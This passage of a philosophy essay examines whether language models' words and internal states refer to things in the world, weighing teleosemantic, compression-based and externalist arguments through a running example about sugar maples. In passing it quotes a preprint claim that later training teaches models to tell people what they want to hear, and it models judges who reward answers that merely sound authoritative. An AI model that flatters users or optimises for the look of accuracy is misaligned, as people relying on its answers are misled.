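If the state represents word statistics or popular belief, the model has made no mistake, although a reader who trusted the sentence would be mistaken. Conversely, a base model that gave "deciduous" a probability of 0.9 would misrepresent its corpus, even though sugar maples are deciduous.

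However, the sceptic who says the model represents only human belief faces a difficulty, because the judges' beliefs are themselves about maples. In one sense, a state can represent that people believe sugar maples to be evergreen without representing sugar maples, just as a clerk can record that 65% of respondents ticked box C without knowing what box C was about. If a fine-tuned model is like the clerk, it represents which sentences people accept, identified by their wording, and doesn't represent the trees. But if it represents *what* people believe, its content is already partly about maples.

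The paper speaks of beliefs "as expressed through textual data and output annotations", which fits the clerk better, and the sceptic's argument depends on that reading. But on that reading, content about "opinion" is also content about text, namely about which sentences people approve of.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly argue that if a language model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens, because its training consists entirely of predicting tokens. This description fits preference training poorly, since preference training does not score tokens against a document. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* avoids the problem by attributing different results to pre-training and fine-tuning.

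The conference paper argues that a system can have competence that bears on the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world. It doesn't conclude that language models understand nothing. Butlin, by contrast, holds that understanding "rash" requires referring to rashes. The two papers broadly agree about what is inside a base model, but disagree about whether a model that didn't refer to the world would also lack understanding.

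### A link borrowed from the raters

Judges who know about trees can push a model towards the truth, as the judges with the forestry handbook did. Florin Cojocariu, who studies philosophy at the University of Bucharest, accepts this in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) but denies that the model's states are therefore about the world. He agrees that training involves genuine selection and asks "selection against what?"

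The flies that the frog's state represents also help determine whether that state survives. In a language model's training, a human rater judges the answers instead, drawing on her own connection to the world. Cojocariu argues that the model only borrows this connection, because training selects the model to match her verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly holds that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort them.

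Rewarding a system based on someone's opinion may not rule out content about the world. Suppose a handler trains a dog to sit beside suitcases that contain explosives, and gives it a treat whenever she believes it has chosen correctly. If she is usually right, it seems natural to say that the dog's state is about explosives, not about what she thinks.

Cojocariu could answer that the dog smells the explosives, while the language model has received only text. He also makes a separate argument about causes. When a fly leaves the frog's view, the frog's neurons stop firing, so the fly controls their state from moment to moment. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's internal numbers, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but no fire controls those numbers now. He calls the frog's relation to the fly causal *coupling* and the model's relation to fires mere causal *ancestry*.

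If reference required coupling to the thing referred to, people could not think about Plato, since nothing he does now affects anyone's thoughts. Cojocariu's wider theory allows such thoughts because it holds that organisms achieve grounding through felt encounters with their surroundings, before they have language. A child learns "hot" from being burned, and her later, more bookish vocabulary builds on words like that. But someone who accepts teleosemantics can reject this further theory about where reference begins, so it can't be added to the numbered argument as a premise both sides grant.

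Cojocariu also imagines people who settle on Mars and bring a language model trained on Earth. The settlers' use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" soon shifts, because gravity is weaker, there is no breathable air outdoors and the storms bring dust instead of rain. The model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Its usage will change only when developers train a new version on what the settlers write. He compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

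But a map of Earth is about Earth, wherever someone carries it. If the model resembles such a map, it has content about the world, and the mistake is relying on it in the wrong place. The frog has the same limitation, since in a pond with pellets and no flies it would keep misrepresenting pellets as prey.

The Mars example does show that the model cannot correct itself when the facts change. Reynolds uses the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" to separate the conditions under which a sentence is true from the ability to detect an error in it. A laboratory may produce the sentence with a calibrated instrument, whose logs and standards can expose an error, while a text-only system may produce it because such numbers are common in that kind of report. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory can find out if it is false.

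### Models of appropriate text

One can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that selection fixes content. Quentin Ruyant, a philosopher at the University of Seville, draws on theories of how scientific models represent their targets in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*. He treats a language model as a model in the same sense as a city map or the equations for a pendulum.

Ruyant favours the theory that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. Someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and her intention doesn't make it even a bad map of Brussels. He argues that the norms for a language model come largely from its makers, who discard texts containing blacklisted words, prefer texts that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and later tune the model to behave as a helpful assistant. He concludes that a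 language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, meaning text that would meet its makers' standards.

When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", Ruyant takes the token to stand for the English word rather than for a kind of astronomical object. He offers three reasons, which he admits are debatable. First, some tokens are fragments that stand for nothing in the world, as when a model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". Second, developers train the models on texts, not on data taken directly from the world. Third, developers call the results models of language.

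None of these reasons is strong. The letters of "maple" don't stand for parts of a tree, but the word still refers to maples. A historian who works only from documents can still write about battles. Developers could have chosen a different name without changing how the model works.

Ruyant's appeal to norms is the more substantial part of his case, but it still gives the world a role, because he counts factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate. If the makers' standards require a true answer about sugar maples, then which texts are appropriate depends partly on the trees' leaves. The model would still represent texts, but one would have to look at trees to tell whether it represented those texts correctly.

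Ruyant's view also leaves room for the output to be about maples in another way. He compares his distinction to the one between using a word and mentioning it, and says that a model may represent words that have meaning in themselves. A playwright who writes the line "Sugar maples are evergreen" is representing what a character says, but the line is still about maples, and it is false. Ruyant thinks of chatbot conversations as fictions in which the user imagines an exchange with a helpful assistant, guided by the model's output. If she later puts one of the model's sentences into her own report, it stops being fiction and becomes a statement she is responsible for.

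### Indifference to truth

Ruyant adds that tracking the truth is not among a language model's functions, largely agreeing with Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. Their paper *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) uses the word "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because she wants to hide it, a bullshitter in this sense is indifferent to it, like a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading.

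Hicks and his co-authors call an utterance made with indifference to its truth *hard bullshit* if the speaker means to mislead people about his aims, and *soft bullshit* if he doesn't. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they would follow from its design, which is to produce convincing text. They grant that such text may be true more often than chance would predict, because people's writing is, but reply that the same would be true of a good human bullshitter. They object to the word "hallucination" because nothing has gone wrong with the model's perception, and because the same process produces its true and false sentences.

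A sentence can be about something even if whoever produced it doesn't care whether it is true. "ChatGPT is bullshit" may seem to deny this, since it says that the models "are not designed to represent the world at all". But suppose a student who hasn't done the reading writes in a botany exam that sugar maples are evergreen. She doesn't care whether this is true, and it is false. If she had guessed "deciduous", she would have cared just as little and written something true. Her examiner can mark the answer wrong only because it is about sugar maples.

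The charge of bullshit implies a lack of content only with a further premise, either that a sentence has content only if its producer aims at truth, or that it has content only if selection favoured the producer for getting the truth. The student is a counterexample to the first version. The second is more defensible as a claim about a model's internal states, since it restates the numbered argument, using "indifferent" to describe training that rewards fit with text or opinion.

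Even so, it wouldn't apply to the printed sentence. The student's words are about maples because of what they mean in English, whatever her attitude to them. The sceptic would also have to show that a model's words cannot inherit their meaning from the people who used them before. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make no such claim. They say it is widely agreed that ChatGPT's sentences are typically meaningful, and they suggest that even someone who disagreed could still talk about them as if they expressed something true or false.

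## The case that selecting for good text can select for tracking the world

Training could keep some of a model's internal states because they fit actual trees, even though a state can fit text about trees without fitting the trees themselves. Some students pass a botany exam because they know botany, although it's possible to pass without knowing any, perhaps by copying. Similarly, a model may predict text about maples well partly because something inside it tracks maples.

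In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, final version February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the possibility that selecting for good text can select for tracking the world. The title adapts the "symbol grounding problem", which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined someone with no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more words. He had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead, but a model that has processed only text seems to be in the same position as the learner. Cojocariu agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the problem is about how representations connect to things in the world, but denies that they have solved it.

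### Two conditions for reference

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state refers to something in the world when it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. The system must also use the state because of the information it carries. Dust on a library shelf may carry information about the pollen outside, but it fails this last requirement because nothing in the library uses that information.

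Their example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Natural selection kept these neurons because they respond to edges, and later stages of vision use their signals. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the outline of a triangle where there is none. The neurons fire even though there is no edge, so they misrepresent what is there.

A language model can be linked to maples only through text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can provide that link. People mention maples near syrup because they make syrup from maple sap. They write that the leaves "turned red and fell" because leaves turn red before they fall. Linguists call this second pattern, in which the form of language matches what it describes, *iconicity*. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is "Veni, vidi, vici", in which the verbs follow the order of the events. A model that learns such patterns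 picks up information about the things that shaped them.

The maples do not have to act on the model directly. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a barometer. A coming storm does not cause the barometer's reading, but the reading still carries information about the storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

One might object that a model's link to the world then depends entirely on people. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this concerns how the model's states get their content, whereas the grounding problem asks whether they have any content without someone to interpret them. Still, in their 2026 Brains Blog post, they accept that the models' complete dependence on people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

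The second condition is harder to meet. A model has a history of selection, but that history must also have given some of its states the function of carrying information about maples, not only about words.

### What predicting tokens is for

One function can serve another, as when the frog's fibres trigger a snap of the tongue that gets the frog a meal. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar distinction for language models. A model's *proximate function* is to predict the next token. Anyone can check its success by comparing the prediction with the document, without looking at the things the document describes. An *ultimate function* is a broader task that the model performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately or solving a practical problem.

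A model that correctly predicted a careless author's mistake about maples would fulfil its proximate function of predicting text, but it would fail at the ultimate function of describing trees accurately, if it had that function.

The distinction does not show that a model has any ultimate function, because the sceptic can accept that it predicts tokens and deny that this serves anything further. People's use of the model to learn about trees is not enough either, since by Butlin's test that may be merely an expedient function. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore need to show that training kept certain states because those states carried information about the world. They offer one argument about preference training and a more tentative one about pre-training.

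### When judges reward accuracy

The *argument from post-training* uses a simplified case. A pre-trained model has learned from example answers to follow instructions, but nobody has trained it specifically to be accurate. Judges compare pairs of its answers and rank them only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then train the model on these rankings by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

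Suppose the model has a state that tends to be active when the tree under discussion sheds its leaves each year. The state carries this information because the model learned from text by people who knew about trees. When someone asks about sugar maples, the state makes "deciduous" more probable. The judges prefer that answer because it is true, so DPO strengthens the state's influence on the output. The same happens with questions about oaks and birches. Training reinforced the state because its information helped the model give true answers, so by the second condition the state now has the function of carrying that information.

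The sentence "Sugar maples are deciduous" can then take its content from the state that helped produce it. Success depends on the trees as well as the wording, a dependence the sceptic said training could not provide.

The argument rests on the premise that the judges reward accuracy and not the appearance of accuracy. To see how much depends on this, suppose the model also has a state that is active when an answer sounds like an encyclopaedia. Judges compare 100 pairs of answers about trees, each with one true answer and one false one:

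| Which answer sounds more authoritative | Number of pairs | Judges who reward accuracy prefer | Judges who reward appearance prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 80 | The true answer | The true answer |
| The false one | 20 | The true answer | The false answer |

The two groups of judges agree on 80 pairs. If the judges reward accuracy, a model can match all 100 verdicts by following the leaf-shedding state, but only 80 by following the encyclopaedia state. If they reward appearance, the numbers are reversed, and the model does best by following style. The leaf-shedding state would then still match 80 verdicts, but only because true answers usually happened to sound authoritative.

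Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to training that makes factual accuracy an explicit criterion, and to the domains where it emphasises accuracy. But an explicit criterion is not enough. Judges who try to reward accuracy will still choose "evergreen" if they believe that sugar maples are evergreen. The argument works only if the judges' choices depend on the facts, as they did when the judges consulted a forestry handbook.

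However, the judges don't need to be right every time. Suppose they know about oaks, birches and hollies but are wrong about sugar maples. Training on their correct verdicts can still strengthen the leaf-shedding state. Their mistaken verdicts on sugar maples tend to weaken it, but not necessarily by as much.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that other standards in preference training also concern the world. Developers commonly want answers to be helpful, harmless and honest. Advice on when to tap a sugar maple is helpful only if the sap runs then, and advice on eating wild plants is harmless only if it doesn't poison anyone. They add that even learning to follow instructions may involve the world, since carrying out many instructions successfully requires getting the facts right. These examples need the same premise as before, because a judge who approves the maple advice without tapping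 a tree is rewarding what looks helpful to her.

### How a model that is often wrong can have content

Suppose a model trained by accurate judges still writes "Sugar maples are evergreen" because its leaf-shedding state failed to become active. That state did not do what training kept it for, so the model has misrepresented sugar maples, just as the frog misrepresents the pellet. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore allow that a model can often state falsehoods and still have states about the world, as long as training selected those states for carrying information about it.

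A model can still produce a false sentence without itself misrepresenting anything. If "evergreen" came only from a habit of copying common phrases, and not from a state of the right kind, the sentence would get no content from inside the model. The same false sentence could therefore reflect the model's own mistake about maples in one case and not in another.

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a language model has content, because he sees it as a relatively marginal procedure and not the reason these models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states. A short stage of training can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little to what the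 model can do.

That reply makes it fairly easy for a system to have content. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device for holding something such as an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller's internal states to guide its behaviour, and people judge whether it succeeds. The theory may imply that some controllers represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they separate content from understanding, as when neurons represent edges without understanding them.

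### Identical models with different histories

If content depends on history, two models with identical internal numbers can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and test it with a version of the philosophers' "swampman", a perfect duplicate of a person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

In their version, developers train one model normally. A second model has never processed any text, but its random starting parameters happen to match the first model's trained parameters exactly. Both models respond identically to every prompt, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the first has states that refer to anything. The second has no informational link to the world, and it has no history of selection to make some of its outputs successes and others failures. They add that it could acquire content quickly if developers trained it, even briefly.

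In another case, the second model has had pre-training but no preference training, and again ends up with the same numbers as the first by luck. It has whatever content pre-training alone can provide, but lacks any content that the first model's states got from preference training. Nobody could find this difference by examining the models.

This follows from any theory on which a thing's history determines its function, including the standard explanation of how a frog can mistake a pellet for prey, though some readers will count it as a reason to reject this one. It means that to find out what a model's states are about, researchers need to know how developers trained it as well as what is inside it.

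By the same reasoning, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that pictures and robotic bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, could link a photograph of a red lobed leaf to the word "maple", but rewarding correct matches need not give its states the function of tracking trees. SayCan uses a language model to break a spoken request into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures do not change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to.

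By contrast, developers train systems such as RT-2 to turn images and instructions into successful movements. If such a robot learned to tap trees, training could keep states that helped it find maples. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics as a more recent example. They also ask which part has content when a system combines a language model with search, memory and other tools. It might be the base model, a planning component or the whole system, and they suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories.

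### Compressing text by tracking its causes

The *argument from pre-training* doesn't rely on judges. It starts from the fact that there are far more descriptions of states of the world than there are states. A model could memorise which sentences follow which, or it could work out the state that the sentences describe and use that to predict what comes next.

Suppose a maple can be in bud, in full leaf, in autumn colour or bare. For each state, writers have 1,000 sentences, any of which may follow any other about the same state. A model that memorised every possible pair would have to store 4 million of them (4 × 1,000 × 1,000). A model that worked out the tree's state would need only 8,000 links, 4,000 from sentences to states and 4,000 from states to sentences, which is 500 times fewer. If writers had 10,000 sentences for each state, there would be 5,000 times fewer links than pairs.

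The tree's state is a *latent variable*, a hidden factor that explains patterns in what one observes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking latent variables is so efficient that training favours internal states that track them. They also appeal to the *information bottleneck* principle, according to which a neural network learns to keep the information in its input that helps predict the output and discard the rest. For predicting the next sentence, the fact that the tree has no leaves may matter more than whether the writer called it "leafless" or "bare".

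Next-token prediction is closely related mathematically to compression. If a model gives a token probability $q$, a suitable code can store that token in about $-\log_2 q$ bits. This is the training loss in a different unit, so a model with a lower loss can compress the text into fewer bits. In the invented corpus, 70 of 100 texts call sugar maples evergreen. A model that matches those proportions needs about 88 bits to store the 100 words. One that also recognises forestry handbooks needs about 58. One that gives the true word a probability of 0.9 everywhere needs about 237.

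A model therefore compresses text best by tracking whatever shaped it. For text about maples, that includes how the trees behave, but also which texts are handbooks and what many writers mistakenly believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière say more generally that for complex data from a structured domain, the most efficient compression follows the causal structure that produced the data.

A low loss also does not guarantee a compact method, because the loss formula does not penalise a model for storing more links. A large enough model could get a low loss on its training texts by memorising them. The pressure to track latent variables comes from the model's limited size and from training on new texts, which it cannot have already memorised.

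Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore claim only that pre-training can give states world-involving functions in limited domains, where the text provides the right kind of learning signal. Their clearest case is a model trained on records of Othello games, in which experimenters found states that track the board. The rules fix which moves are legal, so a model that tracks the pieces can rule out every illegal move. Ordinary writing about trees has no such rules. People joke about maples, misremember them, and write fairy tales in which maples may keep their leaves all winter.

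Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to extend the idea beyond games. They compare a text-only system to scientists who infer microscopic causes from what they can observe. If Bender and Koller's octopus were capable enough, it could form hypotheses about what on the islands produced the messages. But this shows only that a system could work out something about trees from text. Goldstein and Levinstein say there is limited direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses about the world, and they leave open whether the octopus represents anything on the islands.

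### Learning from examples in a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière think *in-context learning* may extend the argument from pre-training. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changing the numbers it learned in training. For instance, a user might write "oak: deciduous; holly: evergreen; sugar maple:" and the model would complete the pattern.

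A large corpus contains many tasks of this kind. To predict the rest of a table, a quiz or a translation, a model has to recognise the task and then perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore describe pre-training as a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over many texts (the outer loop), and the trained model then adapts to each prompt (the inner loop). They cite von Oswald and colleagues, who found that some models trained to predict sequences learn to perform a form of optimisation while processing a prompt.

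The proposed benefit is that a few examples can set a much clearer standard than ordinary text does. The correct answer to the tree prompt depends on whether sugar maples shed their leaves. If the model works out the task and searches internally for a way to perform it, the search may favour patterns of activity that carry information about trees. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, a model learned from examples to turn colour names into numerical colour codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite this as a task in which success depends directly on how the world is.

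This part of the case is less secure than the rest. The model's weights don't change, so whatever the prompt selects lasts only while the model is processing it. Such brief selection may not give a state a function the way evolution or training does. The examples also come from the user, who could mislabel them. If she had labelled oaks "evergreen" and hollies "deciduous", a model that followed her pattern and called sugar maples "evergreen" would have done the task she set.

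### What the comparison with natural selection needs

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that language models are trained only to predict words. They accept that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. In a preprint (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), they also said that later training teaches models "to tell people what they want to hear". In the published version, they omit this and say instead that later training adds other rewards.

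The central reply to the objection that language models only recognise patterns in text is that representing the world could be a means to predicting words. Some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook, so training that rewards good predictions would also favour internal states that track the things the text describes. A further reply is that the same objection would apply to people, because human thought also relies heavily on recognising patterns, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing.

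The frog example supports the first reply. Natural selection favoured frogs that left more offspring, a criterion that does not refer to flies. Catching flies helped frogs leave offspring, and on the usual teleosemantic view this is enough for the frog's state to be about prey. So even if a training formula has no term for maples, that does not by itself prevent a model's states from being about maples.

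Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. Training tends to keep arrangements of a model's *weights* (its adjustable internal numbers) that reduce the loss, much as evolution tends to keep traits that improve an organism's fitness. They say the crucial difference is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights specifically to lower the loss. They consider this difference irrelevant to content, since both processes set a standard by which a system can succeed or fail.

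There is a further difference, which is that evolution chooses among rival organisms while training usually adjusts a single model. For the comparison to hold, what a state does must explain why it is there, even without rivals. The mathematics of training suggests that it can. Each step changes a weight $w$ in proportion to its effect on the loss $L$:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

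Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the weight affects the output only through an internal state $h$, its effect on the loss is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

The first part is how much the loss would change if the state became slightly more active. If changing the state wouldn't affect the loss, this part is zero and the step doesn't change the weight. Training therefore shapes a state according to what it does for the model's output, with no need for random variation or rivals.

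But so far this gives a state only the function of reducing the loss. It has the function of tracking maples only if its information about maples is what made it useful. The state might instead reduce the loss because it carries information about the word "syrup", and its information about trees might be a side effect, as thumping is a side effect of the heart pumping blood. Goldstein and Levinstein's physics example makes it plausible that information about the world is what makes a state useful, but doesn't establish it.

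The frog's case is also more direct than a base model's. Without flies, the firing of the frog's fibres would stop getting it meals, whereas a base model's loss depends only on the documents. Preference training can be closer to the frog's case if the judges check their facts. If sugar maples had been evergreen, judges who looked at the trees would have preferred the opposite answer, and training would have strengthened different states in the model.

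## The case that the words inherit reference from human language

The words in a training corpus referred to things before any model processed them. When a forester wrote "Sugar maples lose their leaves in autumn", her word "maples" already stood for the trees. If a language model can inherit both a word and what it stands for, training doesn't have to connect anything inside the model to the trees. It would matter little that the loss formula has no term for maples, or that judges reward answers that sound familiar.

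This position draws on *externalism* about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave the best-known arguments for externalism about human speakers. Koch extends these arguments to language models in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. He limits his claim to *semantic reference*, what a word stands for, and sets aside *speaker's reference*, what someone means to pick out by using the word. So a model's word "maple" could refer to maples even if the model itself referred to nothing.

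### Speakers who cannot identify what they name

According to an older theory, a name refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Kripke objected that people can refer to something even when they know almost nothing about it or have false beliefs about it. In an example Koch adapts from Kripke, Martha has lived for years in an isolated community in the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist then tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. This false claim is all she has heard about him, yet if she repeats it, or asks whether Obama is still alive, she is talking about Obama.

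In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes a name's reference, typically by giving it to a thing that is present, as parents name a baby. Other people then learn the name from them and pass it on. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if she couldn't tell him from another physicist and has forgotten where she heard of him.

Kripke thought words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger", work in much the same way. Someone might point to a few trees and decide to call everything of that kind a "maple". Real words have messier origins, but the story explains how "maple" could apply to trees nobody had yet seen, and exclude trees that merely looked similar, before anyone knew what makes a tree a maple.

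In Putnam's example, a speaker can't tell elms from beeches and has the same beliefs about both. If she points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false. So her word "beech" refers only to beeches, although nothing in her head separates them from elms. Putnam thinks this is partly because her community has always used the word for beeches, and partly because she *defers* to experts, using "beech" for whatever they take it to refer to.

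Someone who couldn't pick out a sugar maple in a wood could still say something false about sugar maples, and would be referring to them in doing so. A model trained only on text can't pick one out either, but on this view its term "sugar maple" can still refer to them.

### Peano, Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen apply these arguments to language models. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says he proved that arithmetic is incomplete, though Kurt Gödel actually proved it. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his one substantial belief about Peano, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. They also imagine ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand. The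 ants' pattern isn't false, because nothing connects it to Peano.

Suppose that developers train a model on the text that Luke read, and the model produces the same sentence. A sceptic may object that the model has received only linguistic forms, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people used the forms in the training texts to refer, and that this history settles what the forms refer to even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to it either, and wrongly thinks that the name traces back to the person who proved the theorem.

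Whether the model's word "maple" refers to maples, then, depends on whether it traces back to them through the right kind of chain. Mandelkern and Linzen call this a tricky question and don't claim to settle it. They think the word would refer if the model belonged to our speech community, and they take models' ordinary-looking use of language as initial evidence that it does. Members of a community may also have to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is a maple" to "this is a tree". Language models should be able to do this, since connections between words are what they learn best.

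Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imagined man, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages directly from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use English competently. They expect most people to agree that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano.

Izzy's case is good evidence that reference doesn't require sensory contact with the thing referred to. It is weaker evidence about language models, because when Izzy sends the message "Get me out of here!", he presumably wants to get out. Someone who thinks that words refer only if the speaker has intentions can accept that Izzy's words refer and deny that a model's do.

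### Maples, bark and trees

Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen's paper, appeared in the same journal, *Computational Linguistics*, in 2025. Ostertag argues that a word's history, understood simply as a chain of causes, can't determine what the word refers to.

He also uses Putnam's example of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. History seems to explain the difference, since XYZ played no part in how people on Earth came to use the word.

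But the history of the word "water" can't by itself explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Ostertag argues that to explain why one thing is the case and not another, one must cite something that distinguishes them. The word's history doesn't do this, because every sample of H₂O that people called "water" also contained oxygen. Likewise, whenever someone pointed to a maple and used the word "maple", bark, wood and a tree were also present, so the word's history can't by itself explain why "maple" doesn't mean "bark" or "tree".

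Deferring to experts doesn't easily solve the problem. Chemists also call impure drinking water "water", and which mixture of isotopes they count as water depends on the experiment. A defender of the theory would have to say which of the experts' uses count, and Ostertag doubts that a defender could do so without bringing back the beliefs and abilities the theory was supposed to avoid.

This is a serious problem for explaining how "maple" first came to refer to maples, but less clearly one for explaining how a model inherits the word. The people who established the word meant a kind of tree, not its bark, and whatever explains this happened before language models existed. Similarly, we don't need a separate explanation of why "maple" in a photocopied forestry handbook doesn't refer to bark. However, this reply relies on a history that includes what people had in mind as well as a chain of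 causes.

Ostertag also points out that Kripke's chain depends on intentions as well as causes. Kripke thought that whoever learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference didn't depend on deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

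Mandelkern and Linzen had already considered a requirement of this kind. If it required speakers to intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, Luke would be a counterexample. If it required only an implicit intention to go along with the community, young children would meet it, although they can't explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models could too.

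### Training in place of an intention

Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, and argues that their words refer anyway. He starts from the purpose of Kripke's requirement that people who learn a name intend to keep its existing reference. The requirement excludes cases like Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. From then on, his "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark, although he got the name from people who were talking about the emperor.

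Koch then separates learning a word from using it later. People usually use a familiar name automatically, without forming any intention about its reference, so keeping its usual reference must require only that they don't decide to use it differently. A system without intentions meets this condition trivially. Learning a word requires more, because something has to ensure that the learner's use continues other people's. An intention may do this in people, but he argues that pre-training does it in a language model by making the model use words as the training texts use them.

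Similar usage doesn't guarantee the same reference. People on Earth and Twin Earth used "water" in the same ways, but for different liquids. Koch's argument therefore requires that the model use "maple" as people do and that it acquired this usage from people whose word referred to maples. Pre-training on human writing meets both conditions. A model that had the same internal numbers by chance would meet only the first.

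Koch acknowledges that developers could also train a model to depart from human usage. If judges consistently rewarded answers that called holly trees "maples", the model's usage would drift away from the corpus. On Kripke's theory, it is hard to say what the word would then refer to, because its usage could have changed without anyone intending to change its reference.

The philosopher Gareth Evans raised this kind of problem for human names. "Madagascar", for example, once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that for a model, this information could be statistics about which words surround the name. The statistics for "maple" come from texts whose writers got their information mostly from maples, directly or through others.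 So the model's "maple" would refer to maples on Evans's theory too.

### The functions of words

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion while accepting much of the sceptic's case. He agrees that pre-training doesn't give a model's internal states a function that involves the world. He points out that a model could learn to predict text equally well in a sophisticated artificial language whose words stood for nothing. But he argues that words get their content by belonging to an existing language, so what matters is whether a model can take part in that language as ordinary speakers do.

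He first uses Evans's later account of *naming practices*, the bodies of information that a community associates with a name. Some people, the *producers*, deal with the named thing directly and can add to this information, while others, the *consumers*, depend on what the producers pass on. Everyone alive is a consumer of the names of people who died long ago, but we can still use "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle.

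Grindrod regards language models as consumers only. They have stored the information that people associate with names, as shown by how flexibly they rephrase and expand on it. If we extend the account from names to kinds, a forester who examines maples is a producer for "maple", and a model is like a reader who knows the trees only from books. However, Evans's own theory doesn't directly support Grindrod's conclusion, because Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, and Grindrod considers a version without this condition.

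His second theory, from Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, assigns functions to words. People keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in a certain way, because both benefit. For instance, "maple" survives in English partly because it helps people who want syrup find out which trees to tap. This is a function of the word because it helps explain why people keep reproducing it.

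On Millikan's account, a whole declarative sentence also has a function, which is to produce a belief in the hearer. It does this by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, which gives it its truth condition. A sentence keeps this function even when it fails, as "Sugar maples are evergreen" does because no such state of affairs exists.

So the relevant selection took place among English speakers. The sceptic argues that training keeps a model's internal states because they fit text or opinion. That argument could be sound without affecting the function of the word "maple". Butlin makes a similar appeal to the community, but he thinks a system can share the community's concepts only if it already represents things outside language.

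### When copying a word is enough

On Grindrod's reading of Millikan, a string shaped like "maple" counts as a use of the word only if the word's function helps explain why the string appeared. The shape the ants make doesn't count, because it is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks a large language model's output does count, because pre-training has made the model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use the word. He thinks the output doesn't count if a model simply picks the most likely word to follow the previous one.

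This criterion doesn't separate the two models as cleanly as he suggests. "Maple" often follows "sugar" in English because people use the phrase to talk about certain trees. So even in the simple model, the word's function helps explain why it appears, though less directly.

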